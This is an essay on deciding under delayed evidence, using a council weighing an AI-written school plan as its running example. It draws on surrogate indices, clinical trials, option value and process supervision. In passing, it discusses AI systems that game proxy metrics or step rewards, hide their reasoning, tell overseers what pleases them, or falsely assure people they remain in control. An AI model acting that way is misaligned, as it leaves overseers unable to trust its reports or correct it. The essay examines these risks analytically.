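index(*s*, *x*) = average of *Y* among people in the old records with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*

Researchers then run a new randomised trial, collect only the early measures, and calculate everyone's index:

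estimated long-run effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

In the simplest version, each early measure has a fixed weight. Suppose that in the old records, the percentage of pupils who have a job at 25 is 0.25 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading and 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of attendance. If the longer day raises reading scores by 8 points and lowers attendance by 2 percentage points, the predicted effect on employment is 0.25 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 percentage point.

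The prediction is right only if the longer day affects employment entirely through the early measures. Among pupils with the same reading score, attendance and background, those who had the longer day must be just as likely to have a job as those who did not. The old relationship between early measures and jobs must also still hold in the new trial. Suppose pupils lose some confidence because the orchestras closed, and this lowers employment by 2 points without affecting reading or attendance. The longer day then lowers employment by 1 point overall, although the index predicts a gain.

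This would not show up in the early data. Athey and colleagues show that nobody can test these conditions until the trial's long-run outcomes arrive. They recommend using several different measures, partly to protect against teaching to the test. Doing so also makes it less likely that a route is missed.

### Nine years of job training in eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, where 5,445 people took part in a randomised trial, the programme raised average employment over the next nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from the early data. They used records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over nine years.

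| Estimate of the nine-year effect | Using the first 3 months | Using the first 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the early effect on employment would last | 4.9 points | 11.7 points |
| Surrogate index | 1.1 points | 6.1 points |

With eighteen months of data, the index gave an estimate very close to the true effect, while the simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect. A city that could learn this much in eighteen months would have far more chances to change a job-training policy.

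However, the researchers could see that eighteen months was enough and three months was not because they already knew the answer. The records from the other places also took nine years to become available. Those places failed the researchers' test of whether they were comparable to Riverside, though the error was only about one percentage point. Unless the researchers assumed that the whole effect operated through the early measures, the eighteen-month data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

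Early employment is also a natural predictor of later employment, whereas a seven-year-old's reading score is much less directly related to her life at 25. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in earlier studies, which seems the right way to find out where the method works.

### Heart drugs that improved the early indicator

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early indicator that stands in for a patient's eventual outcome. After a heart attack, some people's hearts produce many extra beats, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they could reasonably hope that the drugs would save lives.

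The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. Researchers gave 755 patients either encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped testing both drugs in 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months. They stopped testing a third drug in 1992 because more of the patients taking it died. Yet the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* points out.

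The extra beats predicted death among untreated patients. But the drugs could also cause fatal rhythms, which counting extra beats did not detect. A surrogate index based on those beats would have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

Researchers can reduce this risk by checking across many finished trials whether treatments that improved the indicator also improved the outcome. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends this check to indices that machine learning builds from large numbers of measures. AI could be very useful here, but the check still requires trials in which people waited for the final outcome. For a ten-year school plan written by an AI, that evidence doesn't exist yet, because no city has finished one.

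Goodhart's law applies to an index too. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest index may pick a plan that raises school attendance by fining parents, which might do little for their children's later lives.

### Cancers found early and cancers that appear later

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how results can arrive in stages. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the scans so that one radiologist read some and two read the rest, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

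The researchers' first results on detection, published in 2023, showed that AI-supported screening found at least as many cancers with much less reading. But finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better indicator is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

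Screening caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other group. These figures and the interval rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other had interval cancers. So AI-supported screening found roughly 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared over the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers might have shown up at the next screening or years later, and some might never have caused harm.

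The trial is good evidence that using AI did not increase the number of dangerous cancers that radiologists missed. It can't yet show whether fewer women will die. A faster AI would not provide that answer sooner, because the remaining delay depends on how tumours grow.

### Choosing which outcome to predict

The women and the heart patients wanted to live longer, so the researchers only had to find out whether screening or drugs helped. But the council has to choose *Y* before it can build an index. If it chooses employment at 25, even an index that predicts it perfectly can't show that the council should have cared more about something else.

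It could instead use old surveys that followed children into adulthood, and let *Y* be whether people said at 30 that they were glad of their schooling. Attendance, friendships and dread of Monday mornings might all predict the answer. An index built from these measures would come closer than most early indicators to testing the goal itself. But people whose schools had no orchestra may still be glad of their schooling, and the oldest records come from children who entered a very different job market as adults.

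The council should also look at the separate measures before combining them. In the earlier example, the index was +1 even though attendance fell. A councillor might care that children were staying at home, whatever that predicted about jobs.

### How much AI can speed up learning from the world

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to shorten many of these waits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He accepts that experiments on cells and animals take time, that experiments often have to be done in sequence, and that laws and habits slow progress. He still thinks such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

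Amodei's main reason is that many important discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them in parallel. He also thinks cleverer researchers could have made some discoveries much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune systems, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many things would have to work the first time.

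He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A simple trial needs roughly 16/δ² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of δ standard deviations, which is about 180 people for an effect of 0.3 and about 4,400 for one of 0.06. If AI designs much better drugs, researchers can confirm the benefits with far fewer patients. The argument is strong for benefits but weaker for harms, because a drug, like leaded petrol, can bring an obvious benefit within a month and do slow damage for years.

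Amodei also writes that progress against ageing may depend on finding "non-Goodhart-able biomarkers", early signs of ageing that stay reliable when researchers target them. The heart drugs suggest how hard that could be. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he still expected his "country of geniuses" within a few years.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy and society over decades, as they argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Developers therefore depend on people adopting their products, which happens at human speed. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025)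 adds that many of the limits on AI's power lie, and should lie, outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

The two sides agree that the physical world imposes delays, but they disagree about how many rounds of testing a very capable AI would need and how far institutions will change to let it go faster. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle this, because a proof checker returns a result almost at once. The Swedish trial doesn't settle it either. It began in 2021 and tested an AI that helps radiologists read scans, not one that invents treatments.

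Researchers could get better evidence by following new treatments from the first idea to reliable survival results, and recording how much time was spent on design, getting permission and waiting for patients to respond. If Amodei is right, the total time should fall sharply, and AI-designed drugs should need fewer attempts. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the design stage should shrink while the total time changes much less. Researchers would have to measure survival rather than approvals, because regulators can speed up approvals by accepting weaker early indicators.

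The answer could also differ between fields. Medicine might move several times faster while education hardly speeds up. A seven-year-old will still take eighteen years to reach 25, and the council has to vote on her school this spring, long before those results are in.

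## Choosing well while the results cannot be seen

Since the council has to vote without those results, it could try to make its choice depend less on them. It might prefer a plan it can undo, check the AI's reasoning instead of its results, or think harder about what it wants. It might also put off the biggest decisions and have the AI protect the council's ability to make them later.

### What waiting is worth

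Suppose the councillors think there is a 60 per cent chance that they will be glad they adopted the AI's plan and a 40 per cent chance that they will regret it. The plan would be worth 100 units to the city in the first case and −120 in the second, and they can't go back once they have sold the old buildings. Adopting the plan now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 units on average. Rejecting it is worth 0, so a council that had to decide today should adopt it.

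Now suppose the council can postpone the vote for a year at a cost of 10. Whether it should do so depends on what it will learn in that year:

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Adopt the plan now | 12 |
| Wait, then know for certain | 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 |
| Wait for evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time | 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 − 10 = about 28 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 12 − 10 = 2 |

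In the third row, the council adopts a good plan 48 per cent of the time and a bad one 8 per cent of the time. Waiting beats adopting the plan at once only if the evidence is right at least about 65 per cent of the time.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this way of valuing delay, which suits decisions such as whether to clear a forest. If *V* is the value of going ahead and E means the average, learning the truth before deciding is worth E[max(*V*, 0)] − max(E[*V*], 0). For the council, that is 60 − 12 = 48, or 38 after subtracting the 10 it pays to wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the value before subtracting any cost of waiting is never negative. He adds that being able to postpone is valuable only because people learn something while they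 wait.

The model assumes that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. That is reasonable for a forest, because biologists can study it while it stands. But if the council postpones its plan, no child will live under it, so the councillors may know little more in a year than they do now. They would learn more by adopting the plan in a form they can undo. Suppose that leasing out the old buildings instead of selling them cuts the cost of a regretted plan from 120 to 20. The plan is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, up from 12, so they could pay up to 40 to keep it reversible. They would waste that money if the leases became permanent before they noticed anything wrong.

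Waiting can also do permanent harm. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change, which continues while governments wait for better science. If the city's present schools are bad, a seven-year-old loses a year of good teaching for every year the council takes to decide.

There is little evidence about how much the chance to learn is worth in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the chance to learn justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about a forest's value. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, researchers estimated that committing at once, instead of taking another year to learn more, would cost over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay.

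### Collingridge's dilemma

A council that buys the right to reverse a decision may find that it can use that right only before it has a reason to. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

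His example was the car. In 1908, engineers and governments could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but they could not foresee how millions of cars would affect the air. By the time people knew, they had built their lives around driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. The same could happen with the school plan. After six years of a longer school day, parents will have taken jobs with longer hours, and they may oppose a return to the old timetable even if their children would prefer it.

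Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly, and that finding and fixing it costs little. This advice works well for a bus timetable, but it is much less useful when results come late or stay hidden, because people can't discover the mistakes quickly.

The philosopher Croy (1996) also objects, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, that flexibility costs money and that people can't decide how much to buy without predicting how serious their mistakes will be. Collingridge thought such predictions were impossible for a new technology. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so people need to keep the ones they will want. He concludes that prediction is possible to some degree, and that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

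Collingridge had a partial answer. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he thought people who knew little about a new technology could still avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions. He also preferred many small units to a few large, expensive ones. The council can guess that 40 separate school timetables would be easier to reverse than one 20-year contract covering them all, even if it can't foresee what will go wrong with its plan. I think this approach survives Croy's objection, though it only makes the schools easier to change and doesn't help the councillors notice that they should change them.

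### Checking the steps instead of the results

People often trust something they haven't seen working because they trust how it was made. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, proposed a similar approach to AI called process supervision, in which people judge the steps of an AI's reasoning instead of rewarding it for the final result. They argue that this would help with policy and long-range forecasting, where results are expensive or impossible to collect. They also argue that an AI could not benefit from gaming a measure of results if nobody used one.

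They give the example of working out whether iron supplements would help someone. An AI would clarify the question, search for studies, discard the irrelevant or badly designed ones, and summarise the rest. A person could check any of these steps without waiting to see how the supplements affected anyone.

This requires someone to divide a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, which may be hard for a ten-year plan. Someone also has to judge the steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a legal assistant whose reasoning has 12 steps, and an expert or another AI must mark each one as right or wrong. Supervising by results takes only the final verdict. The written steps must also be the ones the AI relied on, but *ENIGMA* (2025) cites evidence that reasoning models may rationalise or hide their computations. Finally, developers have to resist going back to supervising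 by results. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to do so, because training a whole system on a single measure nearly always improves its performance on that measure.

Much of the evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics, where it has improved AI reasoning. Marking individual steps often reveals errors that don't show in the final answer, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewarding steps gives an AI more feedback than rewarding answers, but that step rewards are easier to game if developers specify them badly.

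Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because someone who knows which steps are valid can nearly always tell whether the answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as an entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the correctness of each step is known. This entropy is close to zero for a proof. But if a school plan with no faulty steps has only a 60 per cent chance of raising scores, the entropy is 0.97 bits, almost as high as the 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The councillors could check every step perfectly and still know little about whether the plan would work.

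Even sound reasoning can serve a mistaken goal. If the aim is to raise test scores, replacing two hours of music with reading may be a good step, and a checker who asks whether the step follows from the instruction should approve it.

Reading the steps could still help councillors discover their goals. A councillor may object to that line whether or not it follows, and so learn something about her goal before any orchestra has closed. The first step in the iron example is to ask what the person hopes to gain. An AI could ask the council the same thing, but the councillors would have to supply the answer. A commenter on Ought's essay suggested that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome they want than supervising complicated reasoning. That seems right for a council that has never agreed on an outcome.

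### Changing a goal by thinking about it

People sometimes discover by thought alone that they have the wrong goal. In 1826 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then 20 and devoted to social reform, asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realised that he would not. He went on supporting reform, but came to believe that people find happiness by aiming at something other than happiness.

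The councillors could ask themselves Mill's question by imagining that every school has met its target. They could also argue with people who disagree, perhaps with an AI's help, or talk to families in cities that have already lengthened the school day. These steps would have very little downside. If a month of them counts as a loss of 1 on the earlier scale instead of 10, they are worth taking even if the council's final verdict is right only 57 per cent of the time.

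Mill's case also shows a weakness of relying on imagination. He was in low spirits when he asked the question, and might have answered yes if he had been happier. A councillor's mood when she pictures the new schools could also affect her answer.

Other people's experience is more reliable, but it is only available after someone has tried the choice. If a hundred cities adopt similar AI plans in the same year, none can learn from the others' regrets in time. They would learn much more if some went first and the rest waited.

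Some faults are hard to notice even when nothing is hidden. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They found that some users had sent personal messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These users could have read every word before sending the message. They had wanted a message that would work, and seem to have realised only later that writing it themselves also mattered to them.

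This is evidence that people can miss a mistake in their goal even when they have all the facts. But the study doesn't show how often this happens, and users who were happy with their messages had less reason to report back. Some of those who regretted theirs may have been in a hurry, in which case an hour's thought would have been enough to catch the mistake. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. That could mean people's first reactions are a poor guide to what they will endorse later, or that many people like having someone else decide.

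Reflection helps least when someone has to judge how much something will matter after years of living with it, as with what L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. A councillor who can imagine one tired child on a Monday morning may find it harder to imagine how she will feel about the two hundredth, or whether she will still notice.

### Having an AI keep the options open

If people can't yet tell what they want, they could ask an AI to put them in a good position to decide later. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) explores this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. This influence should be flexible, like money or security, so that people can use it for whatever they turn out to want. In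 the comments, Christiano says he is thinking of instructions like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits.

For the council, this might mean an AI that saves money, keeps the school buildings and avoids long contracts. That goal is much less likely to be wrong than "raise test scores", because the council could use the money and buildings for almost any kind of school. It is harder to tell whether the AI has achieved the goal.

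In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if an AI trained on things they can check would report it correctly. For example, the balance on a bank statement is accessible, but how much money the account's owner really has may not be, because that depends on who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the money.

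Training may not solve this. Suppose one AI reports what it believes, and another gives whatever answer will most please its trainers. Both tell the truth when the trainers can check, but when they can't, the second AI says what sounds best, and the trainers can't tell the two apart. Either AI might assure the council's members that they are still in control. Christiano saw no obvious solution, though he listed several ideas worth trying, such as using an earlier version of an AI to help check a later one.

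The council could run its own checks, such as canceling a contract, moving some money, or running a few schools for a week without the AI. If any of these proved impossible, it would have found a serious problem. But success would be weaker evidence about larger or later decisions. An AI that let the council cancel a small contract this year might not let it cancel the whole plan in year nine, and by then the staff who knew how to run the schools without AI might have left.

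Another difficulty, which Wei Dai raised in the comments, is that people don't always know which resources will matter, so an AI that respects their mistakes may lose out to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that the AI should follow what people would prefer on reflection. He said this includes a preference to be in control, even though people can't tell whether they are. He accepted that any particular process of reflection might give the wrong answer. Someone checking whether the AI has preserved the right options would therefore need some idea of what people would want on reflection, which the proposal was supposed to let them work out later.

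Some options also expire however carefully an AI guards them. With enough savings, the city could hire music teachers in ten years, but by then the children who might have played in its orchestras would have grown up. And if the councillors only saved during those ten years, they would know little more about how to spend the money. They would probably learn more by letting a few schools keep the old timetable, a few try the longer day and a few build the week around music, and visiting all of them every year.
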